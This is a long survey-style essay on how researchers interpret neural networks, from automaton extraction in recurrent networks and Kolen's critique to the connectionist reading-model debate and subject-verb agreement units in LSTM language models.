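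The choice among machines matters too. One network yielded three different minimised machines at *q* = 3, 6 and 8, all perfect on the training strings. Omlin and Giles chose the smallest, citing Occam's razor, and results on unseen strings supported this choice. But a ten-state machine had produced the data, so the experiment suited a preference for small machines.

### Fool's gold

John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extraction can produce finite-state machines that are illusions. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Extraction groups hidden states into regions because they are close together, which doesn't guarantee this.

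Kolen described a small network in which states that start close together can later produce different outputs. It has three hidden units and outputs A or B depending on whether the first unit is below zero. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step they all gave the output B, by the seventh they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and after fifty they had spread over the network's whole range. An analyst who put the starting points in one region would see a single state lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B, and using smaller regions would only delay this.

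Trained networks need not scatter nearby states so quickly. Omlin and Giles's networks were right more than 95 per cent of the time on strings of 1,000 symbols, and their answers would have been close to guesses if they had scattered states that fast. Kolen showed that an analyst cannot simply assume that regions are well behaved, but his result does not establish how often this assumption fails in practice.

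His other objection came from work with Jordan Pollack. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes *r* if the dot is on the right and *l* if it is on the left. The dot spends equal time on each side, so a run of *r*s is followed by a run of *l*s whose length differs by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, these runs can be any length. No finite-state machine can recognise the resulting language, because it would have to count the *r*s without limit. The language needs a context-free grammar, the next class up in Chomsky's hierarchy.

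If the observer instead divides the wheel into three regions, *r*, *c* and *l*, the record has three runs of nearly equal length. The language of such records needs a context-sensitive grammar, a higher class again, although the wheel has not changed. Kolen and Pollack called this the observers' paradox, which became the title of a longer 1995 article. They concluded that computational complexity is not an intrinsic property of a physical system. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen attributed the equivalence between a network and a finite-state machine to "the researcher's bias".

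The wheel example is weaker than it first appears. At any fixed speed, the wheel produces at most three different pairs of runs, which a finite-state machine can handle. The higher classes appear only when the observer collects wheels of many speeds, or when the speed keeps changing, as in a second version of the example. The wheel also has no task, whereas a network that classifies strings gives the same answers however an analyst divides its hidden space, and those answers limit which machines can describe it.

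Kolen made an exception for engineering, where the goal is a finite-state machine and the network is only a means of finding one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) mentions credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields that may require validation before a model is used. Kolen's objection is not a problem there if an extracted machine replaces the network, but it matters a great deal if the network stays in use and the machine serves as evidence that the network is safe.

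### A state that halves and doubles

A small invented network shows how the choice of regions determines the machine. Its one hidden number starts at 1. Each *a* halves the number and each *b* doubles it, so *aaab* leaves it at 1/4. For a string of any length, the number gives the exact difference between the counts of *a*s and *b*s, and it equals 1 exactly when the counts are equal.

Suppose an analyst divides the possible values into a low region, below 1, and a high region, 1 or more. From the low region, a *b* can lead to either region, because 1/2 becomes 1 but 1/4 becomes 1/2. From the high region, an *a* can also lead to either one, because 1 becomes 1/2 but 2 becomes 1. A machine with these regions as its states is ambiguous, since the same state and symbol can lead to different states.

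Omlin and Giles's procedure would hide this ambiguity. The first number to reach the low region is 1/2, so the procedure records that *b* always leads from low to high. The first number in the high region is 1, so it records that *a* always leads from high to low. The result is a deterministic two-state machine whose state depends only on the last letter. After *ba*, the machine is in the low state, although the number is 1, which is in the high region.

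Finer regions give a larger machine that fails later:

| Regions | What the machine remembers | A shortest string it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| below 1; 1 or more | the last letter | *ba* |
| 1/2 or less; 1; 2 or more | the difference, up to one | *aab* |
| 1/4 or less; 1/2; 1; 2; 4 or more | the difference, up to two | *aaab* |
| 1/8 or less; 1/4; 1/2; 1; 2; 4; 8 or more | the difference, up to three | *aaaab* |

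No finite number of regions is enough. There are *k* + 1 whole numbers from 0 to *k*, so a machine with *k* states must be in the same state after two different numbers of *a*s in that range. Suppose these are three and five. Three *b*s then bring the hidden number back to 1 in the first case but only to 1/4 in the second, while the machine ends in the same state both times.

On a real computer with standard 64-bit arithmetic, the number becomes zero at the 1,075th *a* in a row, and doubling zero still gives zero. Strictly speaking, then, this network is a finite-state machine with about 2,100 states, but "halve for *a*, double for *b*" is a far more useful description.

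The shorter description treats the network as a dynamical system, a set of quantities and a rule for how they change at each step. Kolen recommended this approach for recurrent networks in general. It also suits networks that learn to count, such as those in *Representation Beyond Finite States* by Wiles, Blair and Bodén. These networks learned to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages through the movement of their activations. A dynamical description requires no regions, but the analyst still has to find the quantity that matters and a simple rule for it. This is easy with one hidden unit but much harder with the 70 in Elman's network.

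### Extraction by queries

Kolen's definition of a state suggests another answer to his objection. An analyst can distinguish two hidden states only if the network, starting from each, answers differently on some continuation of the input. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) built a method on this principle in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, using Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, published in 1987.

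L\* learns a finite-state machine from two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which can be checked by running the trained network on it. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct. Nobody can check every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed machine with a rough one built by dividing the network's hidden space into regions, starting with a single region. When the two machines give different results for a string, the program runs the network on it. If the proposed machine is wrong, L\* uses the string to improve it. If the rough machine is wrong, the program splits the region that had combined different states.

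The regions therefore serve only to find mistakes, and every state in the final machine is there because particular strings require it. The analyst still has to choose how finely to make the first split. In one experiment, the program stopped too early, with a two-state machine that described the network poorly. Even when the two machines agree completely, both may differ from the network on a string the search never reached.

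Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. They also trained 54 networks on random regular languages and recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of them. For comparison, they applied Omlin and Giles's fixed regions with *q* = 2 to some of their networks. This method had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

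Their most informative test used balanced brackets, a language that requires counting, like the halving and doubling example. Each machine that L\* proposed handled brackets nested to a limited depth, and each correction raised that limit by one, up to eight. Near the end, the search found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles's smallest machines had left out errors of this kind.

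The method also found errors in a network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses. The network had scored 100 per cent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it wrongly accepted "25.net". The program produced no usable machine for this network. The last machine it completed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small machine could describe what the network had learned.

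Later methods extract similar machines in other ways. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) obtains faithful machines for all the Tomita languages by merging states. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici) extracts machines from a network trained on language prediction, based on the network's behavior rather than its weights.

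Kolen's problem is harder to avoid when networks predict, because their outputs are graded and two histories rarely produce exactly the same ones. The analyst has to decide how large a difference counts, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues did with their threshold of 0.3. Weiss (2021) lists methods for extracting other types of machine, including weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers, and pushdown automata, which have a memory for nesting. These machines can describe more networks, but the analyst still chooses the type in advance.

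### Extraction and transformers

Rule extraction became less common as networks grew. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, explain that on large networks the old methods either took too much computation or gave results that were hard to interpret. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count the work of Giles and Omlin as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. They liken that work to recent attempts to find circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) in large language models.

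To extract a finite-state machine from a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, the analyst also has to decide which activations to treat as the state. A recurrent network passes one hidden state from each word to the next, so that is the obvious place to look for the machine's states. A transformer can use its representations of all the earlier words, and their number grows with the text.

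Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this with small two-layer transformers. The transformers learned to predict sequences from a process that moved randomly between four hidden states with known probabilities. X sorted the activations from one layer into four groups, matched the groups to the true states, and checked whether the groups followed one another as often as expected from the true probabilities. The table gives the mismatch, which would be 0 for perfect recovery.

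| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| less clearly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| hardly at all | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easiest case, a transformer with random weights yielded almost as good a machine as a trained one, so the result is little evidence of learning. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case. In the hardest case, the analysis recovered nothing, although the trained networks' predictions were close to the best possible. X also supplied the correct number of states and used the states' true labels to match the groups, information that would not be available for ordinary text.

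Two other papers from 2026 concern how large such a machine must be. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* considers grammars with a fixed limit on nesting. A finite-state machine can represent such a grammar, but the number of states grows exponentially with that limit. The paper constructs transformers that avoid this growth by using successive layers to process successive levels of the grammar.

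*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with ordinary computer arithmetic can be matched bit for bit by an automaton, up to the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Each state must hold a full list of activations, so 512 activations of 16 bits each allow 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. The automaton reproduces the original computation one sub-layer at a time, which makes it no easier to understand.

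## The reading-aloud network and whether a network explains anything

A network can match human behaviour closely even when its builders cannot say why it does. Psychologists have argued over whether such a network explains the behaviour, and much of that argument was about a network that read English words aloud.

English spelling is mostly regular. *Hate* and *gave* follow the usual pattern, but *have* doesn't. Readers can pronounce both kinds of word, as well as invented words such as *mave*. In the 1980s many psychologists explained this with two mental routes from print to speech. They argued that readers need one route to look up whole words like *yacht* and *colonel* in a stored list, and another to apply pronunciation rules to invented words like *slint*. In *A distributed developmental model of word recognition and naming*, Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) replaced both routes with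 a single network that contained no list of words and no rules.

### A random code for letters

The network had 400 units for letters, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sounds. The sound units were the Wickelfeatures of the past-tense network, so half of the code had phonetics built in. The letter units were new, but they also coded words as overlapping triples, so *make* became #MA, MAK, AKE and KE#. Each letter unit had a randomly drawn table of ten first letters, ten middle letters and ten last letters, and it switched on if the word contained any of the 1,000 triples the table allowed.

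Each triple switched on about 20 of the 400 units. The tables were random, but similar spellings still got similar codes. For example, MAK and MAV differ only in their last letter. A unit that responds to MAK has K and nine of the 26 other symbols (25 letters and the word edge) in its list of last letters, so it has about a one-in-three chance of also responding to MAV. The two triples therefore share about seven units, whereas two triples with nothing in common share about one. Seidenberg and McClelland wanted to build in "very little specifically about the correspondences between spelling and sound", and the letter code fits that description well.

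Seidenberg and McClelland trained the network by backpropagation on 2,897 words of one syllable. In each of 250 rounds, a word's chance of appearing rose with the logarithm of its frequency. *The* therefore appeared only about ten times as often as *rake*, although it is about 69,000 times as common in print. They chose this partly because realistic frequencies would have taken some five million trials instead of 150,000. But they also argued that beginners' books have a narrower range of frequencies than adult texts, and that the training set left out relatives of rare words, such as *dunked* and *dunking*. A better defence than either argument is that they got the same pattern of results in another simulation with a broader range of frequencies.

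They scored the network by comparing its output with the correct pronunciation and with every alternative that differed from it by one sound. For 77 words, or 2.7 per cent, an alternative fitted better. Some of these mistakes were of a kind that children make, such as giving *brooch* the vowel of *broom*. In five other cases the experimenters had typed in the wrong target, and the output was closer to the right one. For example, they had trained the network to end *jays* with an *s* sound, but it produced a *z*, as in *days*.

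Seidenberg and McClelland also used the comparison to get a substitute for reaction times. A word's error score is the sum of the squared differences between the output and the correct pattern. In most of the experiments they simulated, people took about ten milliseconds per point of error to begin saying a word, plus a constant of 500 to 600 milliseconds. So a word with a score of 8 would take about 40 milliseconds longer than one with a score of 4. The fit surprised them because the scores depended on fairly arbitrary choices, including the number of letter units, the size of their tables and the decision to use the weights from round 250.

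### Invented words and a new code

The network was much worse at invented words. Derek Besner and colleagues tested it on several lists of them in 1990, and it read only between half and two-thirds of the words acceptably, while skilled readers get about nine in ten right. This was a serious failure, because reading invented words was the job the rules were supposed to do.

The triples were a likely cause. What the network learned about the *m* in *make* carried over well to *made* and *mate*, which also contain #MA, but less well to *mile* and *small*, so it had to relearn much the same fact about *m* in each new setting. *Understanding normal and impaired word reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) introduced a code based on position in the syllable, with one set of units for the onset (the consonants before the vowel), another for the vowel and a third for the coda (whatever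 follows). An *m* in the onset switched on the same unit in *make*, *mile*, *small* and *mave*. Letter groups that usually spell one sound, such as *th* and *ea*, had their own units. Networks with this code learned both regular words and exceptions, including rare ones, and read invented words as well as skilled readers did.

The new code is more linguistic than the old one. Whether it is also ad hoc depends on the part in question. Its designers introduced it because the old one had failed, which can be a good reason to reconsider an assumption. Onsets and codas have independent support, because linguists use them to describe which sounds can go together. English allows *str* at the start of a syllable, for example, but not at the end. The units for letter groups are harder to defend. The letters *ea* have their own unit because they tend to spell a single sound, which is part of what the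 network was supposed to learn.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already noticed that designers were borrowing features from existing linguistic analyses and adapting them, "generally in somewhat ad hoc ways", to suit their networks. He thought the adaptations should follow from principles of how networks compute, since otherwise the connectionist hypothesis would contribute nothing to the account of mental representation. The 1996 code meets this requirement better than the blurring of 1986, because a network stores what it learns about a unit in that unit's weights. When a letter has the same unit in many words, the network can use what it has learned from all of them.

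Another model suggests that pooling what a network learns about each letter mattered more than the syllable. Bullinaria, at the University of Edinburgh, adapted NETtalk. His networks used no Wickelfeatures, were not limited to one syllable, and did not need letters and sounds to be lined up beforehand. The best of them correctly read all of Seidenberg and McClelland's training words and more than 95 per cent of a standard set of invented words. This design also pools what the network learns about a letter, because each letter in turn passes through the middle position of the input window.

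*The Emergence of Phonology from the Interplay of Speech*, a later paper that Plaut co-wrote, tries to do without predefined phonemes and onsets. Its network develops these groupings as it learns to understand and produce speech. That makes it more plausible that children already have something like the 1996 sound code when they start to read. It doesn't make the letter groups more plausible, because nobody learns those from speech.

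### McCloskey's objection

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of a theory. A programmer who turns the two-route theory into a program knows which parts the theory requires and which are only needed to make the program run. Seidenberg and McClelland had the same understanding of their network's architecture, code and learning rule, but its procedure for turning letters into sounds lay in about 250,000 weights that nobody had chosen. They could not say which properties of that procedure made the network behave like a reader and which were incidental.

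*On the Nature of Connectionist Conceptualizations and Connectionist Explanations* (Yap and Shirai, 1994) reports that McCloskey asked which regularities and which peculiarities of single words the network had learned, and how the weights held this knowledge. He also asked how the network arrived at different sounds for the *a* in *hate* and *have*, and at a suitable one in *mave*. He did not think it was enough to answer that representations are distributed and that similar words have similar representations. Still, he thought networks could help researchers develop theories, and he compared them to animal models in biology, which are useful because experimenters can do things to them that they can't do to people.

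Other reading researchers agreed. Forster, in *Computational modeling and elementary process analysis in visual word recognition*, wrote that "a simulation is not equivalent to an explanation" and asked for a detailed theory of how the network does its task. Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, distinguished a network's architecture, which its designers choose, from its functional architecture, the division of labour that develops during training. Psychologists want to know the functional architecture. The reading network has one hidden layer, but some of its hidden units might have come to serve as a list of exceptions while others handled the regular patterns. In that case, it would have two routes after all.

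Plaut and McClelland had looked for such a division in a 1993 version of the model and found none. Coltheart replied that the network had only 100 hidden units, too few to give each of the roughly 700 exception words in the training set its own unit. He added that the number of units was arbitrary and that more units might have changed the result. He suggested a test using a network with enough hidden units for a word-by-word solution. The experimenter would first set the weights by hand to show that this solution works, then train the network from small random weights to see whether it ever finds the solution. In his own experience, which he called extremely limited, networks did not find it.

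Coltheart, who was defending his own two-route theory, concluded that psychologists should wire their networks by hand. This would answer McCloskey's objection, because the designer of a hand-wired network knows what each part is for. But the designer also has to supply every category in advance. A trained network can learn something its designers didn't expect, though they then have to find out what it has learned.

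A working network is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, even if its builders don't know how it works. Coltheart had claimed that no single procedure could accurately read both *pint* and the invented word *zint*. *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords* (Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg, 1995) showed that a single network could learn to read both exception words and invented ones. Coltheart accepted that, if Plaut and his colleagues were right, the choice between one route and two would depend on experiments with human readers.

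### Seidenberg's reply

Mark Seidenberg answered McCloskey in 1993 with a distinction he took from Chomsky. A descriptive theory starts from experimental results, organises them and predicts new ones. An explanatory theory derives the results from "a small set of concepts that are independently motivated" (quoted in Goldsmith, 1998, *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*). Seidenberg considered the two-route theory descriptive and his own approach explanatory. On his account, an explanation of reading combines general principles of connectionist learning, which were not devised for reading, with the facts of English spelling and pronunciation.

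This attractive standard is close to Plunkett's promise to do without ad hoc assumptions, but it gives up the idea that the network itself is the theory. If the principles explain the behaviour, the network is only evidence that they are sufficient, and it is good evidence only if the principles, rather than incidental choices, produced its behaviour. The 1989 network failed on invented words, and a new code fixed the problem without any change to the principles. So the principles alone had not determined whether the network would read like a person. Seidenberg could count the code among the facts of the domain, but he would then need to limit what counts as such a fact, or no failure could count against the principles.

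He responded to the question about *hate*, *have* and *mave* by saying that researchers could observe the hidden units for different correspondences between spelling and sound. He added that the model's claims concerned the form of the knowledge, and that he and McClelland had chosen their analyses accordingly. His first point indicates where an answer might be found but does not give one. Yap and Shirai tried to supply one with Elman's cluster trees and plots, which they took as proof that researchers can analyse hidden units. But Elman's network had a different task, so this evidence did not answer the question about *mave*.

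Plaut and colleagues gave a much better answer for one well-known effect. People read common exceptions such as *have* about as quickly as regular words, but they are slower with rare exceptions such as *pint*. Plaut and colleagues worked out mathematically why this should happen in a simpler network with no hidden units. There, the input to an output unit is a sum. One part grows with the frequency of the word itself. Similar words with the same pronunciation add to it and similar words with a different pronunciation subtract from it, each in proportion to its frequency and its similarity. The unit then converts the sum *x* into an activation of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Some invented values show the consequence:

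| Word | From the word itself | From similar words | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare, regular | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| rare, exception | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| common, regular | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |
| common, exception | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.95 |

The rare word loses 0.38 by being an exception, but the common word loses only 0.04, because the curve flattens as the sum grows. The analysis traces this effect to overlapping codes, weights that accumulate over examples and an activation function that levels off. None of these was introduced to explain reading. The analysis also rules out some other explanations, such as the number of hidden units, because the simple network has none and still shows the effect. The equation is exact only for that network, but this is the kind of account McCloskey had asked for.

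Experiments can achieve something similar when the mathematics is too hard. Goldsmith describes work by David Plaut and Tim Shallice on a network that reproduced deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage confuse written words both with similar-looking words and with words of related meaning. Plaut and Shallice varied the network's architecture, training procedure and scoring method, but the mixture of errors hardly changed. All the versions represented each word's meaning as a stable attractor, a state the network settles into from any nearby state. Seidenberg's distinction answers McCloskey where someone has done this further work, but no one had done it for *mave*.

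### Where the theory is

The argument resumed in 1998 in *Psycoloquy*, an electronic journal that published articles together with commentaries. Christopher Green, a psychologist in Toronto, looked for the theoretical terms of a connectionist model, the counterparts of *electron* or *gene*. He rejected the obvious candidates, the units and connections, because there were hundreds or thousands of them, many were optional, and none corresponded to anything in the mental process. He concluded that researchers learn little or nothing about reading or memory from such a model. He proposed treating networks as literal models of the brain and allowing only units, connections and learning rules that obey principles known to be true of neurons.

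In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) illustrates the complaint with a historian who trains a network on the conditions before many past uprisings. Given the conditions in France before 1789, the network correctly outputs the overthrow of the government, and it does equally well in other cases. But its hidden units match nothing in history or politics, so Green doubts that the historian learns anything about revolutions from it. He had the same difficulty with a network he built himself, which learned 80 per cent of a set of standard transformations in logic and then got the remaining 20 per cent right without further training. He could find no logical rule in its hidden units.

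The historian could still experiment on the network. She could remove the price of bread from its inputs and retrain it. If it still predicted revolutions correctly, she would learn that the other variables carry enough information to predict them, though this would fall short of a theory of revolution.

Goldsmith's commentary rejected Green's starting point, arguing that theories are put forward by scientists rather than models, so nobody should expect to find the theory by listing the model's parts. The theoretical terms, such as *attractor*, describe how the whole network behaves, and the theory itself is in the modeller's article. This deals with Green's puzzle about the units and is consistent with McCloskey's view that the network is not a theory. It also means that a person has to supply the terms of every connectionist explanation. *Attractor* comes from the mathematics of dynamical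 systems and *onset* from linguistics, so connectionists can avoid linguistic terms only by choosing others that work equally well.

Green's remedy looks less promising, for reasons that Smolensky had given ten years earlier. He found important differences between typical networks and the cerebral cortex. For example, units have no location in space, and they send one kind of signal where neurons send many. A more serious problem was that neuroscience mostly described the brain's structure, while modellers need to know how its activity changes over time. He likened this to modelling the solar system with plenty of data on the coloured bands of the planets but without Newton's laws. Measurements of the brain have improved greatly since 1988, but they still don't specify a circuit for reading that modellers could copy.

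### Rules as approximations

Smolensky's own proposal distinguished three levels of description. Theories at the conceptual level refer to things people can name, such as words and rules. The units of a network belong to a "subconceptual" level, between the conceptual level and that of neurons, and a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units. He suggested that symbolic theories are related to network theories as classical mechanics is to quantum mechanics. The network theory describes the fine structure accurately, and the symbolic theory approximates the large-scale behaviour. He expected the approximation to be good when people consciously follow a rule, as beginners do in a foreign language, but only rough for intuitive skills such as fluent speech.

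On this view, an explanation of a network can legitimately use linguistic categories if someone can say where they hold and how inaccurate they are. Smolensky gave network theorists the task of finding out when the symbolic approximation is valid and explaining why. Physicists can do this for classical mechanics by calculating its error. Without a comparable calculation for language, it is only a hope that the analogy holds.

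The equation for frequency and consistency shows why a psychologist who studied the network's behaviour might well have inferred that it contained a list of words and a set of rules, although it contains neither. When a word is very common, its own contribution is so large that similar words hardly affect the result, and the network behaves as if it had looked the word up in a list. An invented word makes no contribution of its own, so the result depends entirely on similar words, and the network behaves as if it had applied a rule. The two-route theory therefore describes both extremes fairly well but fails for rare words like *pint*, where the word's own contribution and that of similar words are about the same size.

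### Language models and theories of language

The dispute over large language models repeats many of these arguments. In *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, Veres (2022) proposes calling them corpus models, because they model the text they learned from. His main argument is that a network's success with English doesn't show that English needs no grammar of symbols and rules. Networks trained on program code also write working programs, so the same reasoning would imply that programming languages need no grammar, yet they have grammars by design. Chomsky's phrase-structure rules inspired John Backus's notation for defining those grammars, and the Python 3.9 specification still partly relies on that notation.

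This is a good argument against anyone who takes performance alone as a refutation of grammar. Like McCloskey's, it rests on the point that behaviour does not reveal the mechanism. Python has an official grammar that anyone can read, but the argument leaves open the disputed question of whether English has a grammar of that kind. The network may also have recovered Python's grammar from examples, in which case "corpus model" describes the source of its knowledge but not its content.

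Veres considers that possibility using Pinker and Prince's distinction between implementational networks, which carry out symbolic rules in another form, and eliminative networks, which have no parts or steps that correspond to those rules. Only an eliminative network would rival a grammar, and he gives reasons to think today's models are eliminative. One is that such a network treats *Tuesday* and *Thursday* alike because their lists of numbers are similar, whereas a symbolic system would need a statement that both are days. That fairly describes how the models represent words, but it doesn't settle how they combine them.

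Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. They say that the models are not a complete theory of language and that no one has such a theory. They give their fullest answer to the objection that the models are like epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the motions of the planets. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so a good fit is no evidence of why the planets move as they do. If networks can approximate anything, their success with language might be equally uninformative.

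Futrell and Mahowald's first answer distinguishes what a network can represent from what it tends to learn. A very large network could memorise its training data, but in practice such networks often generalise better than smaller ones. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this to the training process, which mildly favours simple solutions without excluding any others. The linguist Marco Baroni also denies that these networks are blank slates. Epicycles have no such bias, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. However, a bias towards simplicity does not yet explain why English has relative clauses.

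The second answer is a principle that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed for vision research. An easy problem has many solutions. There are dozens of ways to sort a list of numbers, for example. A hard problem, with many competing constraints, probably has few, so two systems that solve it are likely to have arrived at similar solutions. Futrell and Mahowald cite as a precedent a network trained only to recognise objects, whose successive layers came to resemble successive stages of visual processing in primate brains.

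This principle addresses Coltheart's worry that training may find a solution other than the human one. It also suggests he was right to worry about the reading networks, because pronouncing three thousand short words is a fairly easy problem that both one-route and two-route systems can solve. Language as a whole is far harder, so there is more reason to expect networks and people to solve it in similar ways. However, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge, language models learn from vastly more words than any child hears. People have to learn from little data, and a system without that constraint may use solutions that people could not. The principle is therefore a reason to look for similarities, but researchers still have to check whether they exist.

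Language models, like the reading network, have refuted claims of impossibility. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2015 review in which Martin Everaert and colleagues argued that statistical approaches could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without the right built-in formal structures. Later experiments found that language models are sensitive to dependencies of this general kind. Linguists may still believe that grammatical structure is innate, but they can no longer argue for this on the ground that learning from statistics must fail.

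Futrell and Mahowald call language models "model systems", a term biologists also use for fruit flies and mice. McCloskey had recommended much the same status for networks in 1991. Futrell and Mahowald also cite Sadi Carnot, who was trying to understand steam engines in 1824 when he used what they describe as an ad hoc concept. That concept later developed into entropy and became fundamental to physics. So a concept introduced to make sense of one machine may turn out to have much wider support, though nobody could have known this at the time from the steam engine alone.

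They say the philosopher Raphaël Millière holds a similar middle position. Millière argued in 2024 that experiments with language models can constrain theories of how people learn language if researchers control what the models learn from and intervene on their internal states. Researchers can't do either to nearly the same degree with people.

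## Subject–verb agreement in networks trained on raw text

Elman's grammar networks learned from sentences he had generated with a grammar. By 2016 researchers could train recurrent networks on large amounts of ordinary text, and they asked again what a network learns about grammar from words alone. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used a test of subject–verb agreement that soon became standard.

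In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with its subject, *keys*, although *cabinet* is closer. A noun like *cabinet*, which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. To test a network on agreement, researchers give it the sentence up to the verb and check whether it favours *are* over *is*. Linguists treat agreement as evidence of sentence structure because any number of words, including other nouns, can separate a subject from its verb.

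*What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 95 per cent of subject–verb pairs in Wikipedia have no attractor (a noun between the subject and verb that differs in number from the subject), and only 0.25 per cent have three or more. A network could therefore get about 95 per cent of verbs right by agreeing with the nearest noun, so a high average score is little evidence that it has learned grammar.

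### Four training tasks

Linzen and colleagues used small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks with gates that control what each unit keeps from one word to the next. They trained the networks on four tasks, three of which provided direct information about grammar.

| Training task | Agreement errors |
|---|---|
| say whether the coming verb is singular or plural | 0.83% |
| choose between two forms of a given verb | 0.80% |
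| judge whether a whole sentence is grammatical | 2.5% |
| predict the next word | 6.78% |

A network given only the common nouns of each sentence and trained to predict the verb's number had an error rate of 4.2 per cent, lower than that of the next-word network. With four attractors, the error rate was 17.6 per cent for the network trained on the verb's number and more than 50 per cent for the next-word network. A much larger next-word model from Google, with about a billion weights, still had an error rate of 28.5 per cent with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement.

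Their text was not entirely raw, because they replaced rare words with part-of-speech tags, which mark nouns as singular or plural. This affected 9.6 per cent of all words and 7.1 per cent of subjects. If anything, this help makes the next-word network's failure more striking, but it makes the other networks' success slightly less impressive.

### Grammatical nonsense

A network could also pass the test without any grammar by learning which nouns and verbs usually go together. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it may have learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed this cue by replacing every content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and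 finds". The idea and the title come from Chomsky's grammatical but meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

The LSTMs were trained to predict the next word, using 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. In every test sentence, at least three words separated the two words that agreed. The last column of the table gives the scores of a model based on counts of sequences of up to five words.

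| Language | LSTM, real sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5 per cent on the real sentences and 88.4 per cent on the nonsense ones, slightly better than the network. The English scores are rough because they come from 41 real sentences and their nonsense versions.

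Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English network on Linzen's sentences. It did far better than his next-word networks and almost as well as the one he had trained directly on agreement. The pessimistic conclusion of 2016 therefore applied to particular networks, not to next-word prediction in general, much as Elman's need to start small had turned out to depend on his settings. Gulordava and colleagues tried 68 settings for each language and selected the networks that best predicted ordinary text, without looking at agreement, so the choice was not ad hoc.

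These networks were trained on text split into whole words, with a single symbol replacing any word outside the 50,000 most common, and nothing marked a word as a noun or as plural. The researchers used grammatical information only to build the test, which they drew from treebanks, collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. It is much better to use this information in the test than in the training text, since a test of grammar requires it.

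Transformers later did better still. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that BERT, a small one by current standards, was nearly perfect on the agreement test even with several attractors. (BERT also sees the words after the verb, so its task was slightly different.)

### Two units out of 1,300

None of this explains how a network gets agreement right. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took Gulordava's English network apart to find out. It had two layers of 650 units. Each unit in an LSTM has a memory cell, whose content after word *t* is

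*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *n*ₜ,

where *n*ₜ is new information, and the forget gate *f* and the input gate *i* lie between 0 and 1. When *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, the old content stays exactly as it was. A unit could therefore carry the number of *boy* through "the boy near the cars greets" by taking it in at the subject, then holding *f* near 1 and *i* near 0 until the verb.

Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the agreement test. Only two removals consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on sentences with attractors. Unit 988 mattered for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones.

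| Sentence type | Intact | Without 988 | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |

The network still handled easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" after either removal. It also coded number across many other units, but this distributed code followed the most recent noun, so it worked only over short distances.

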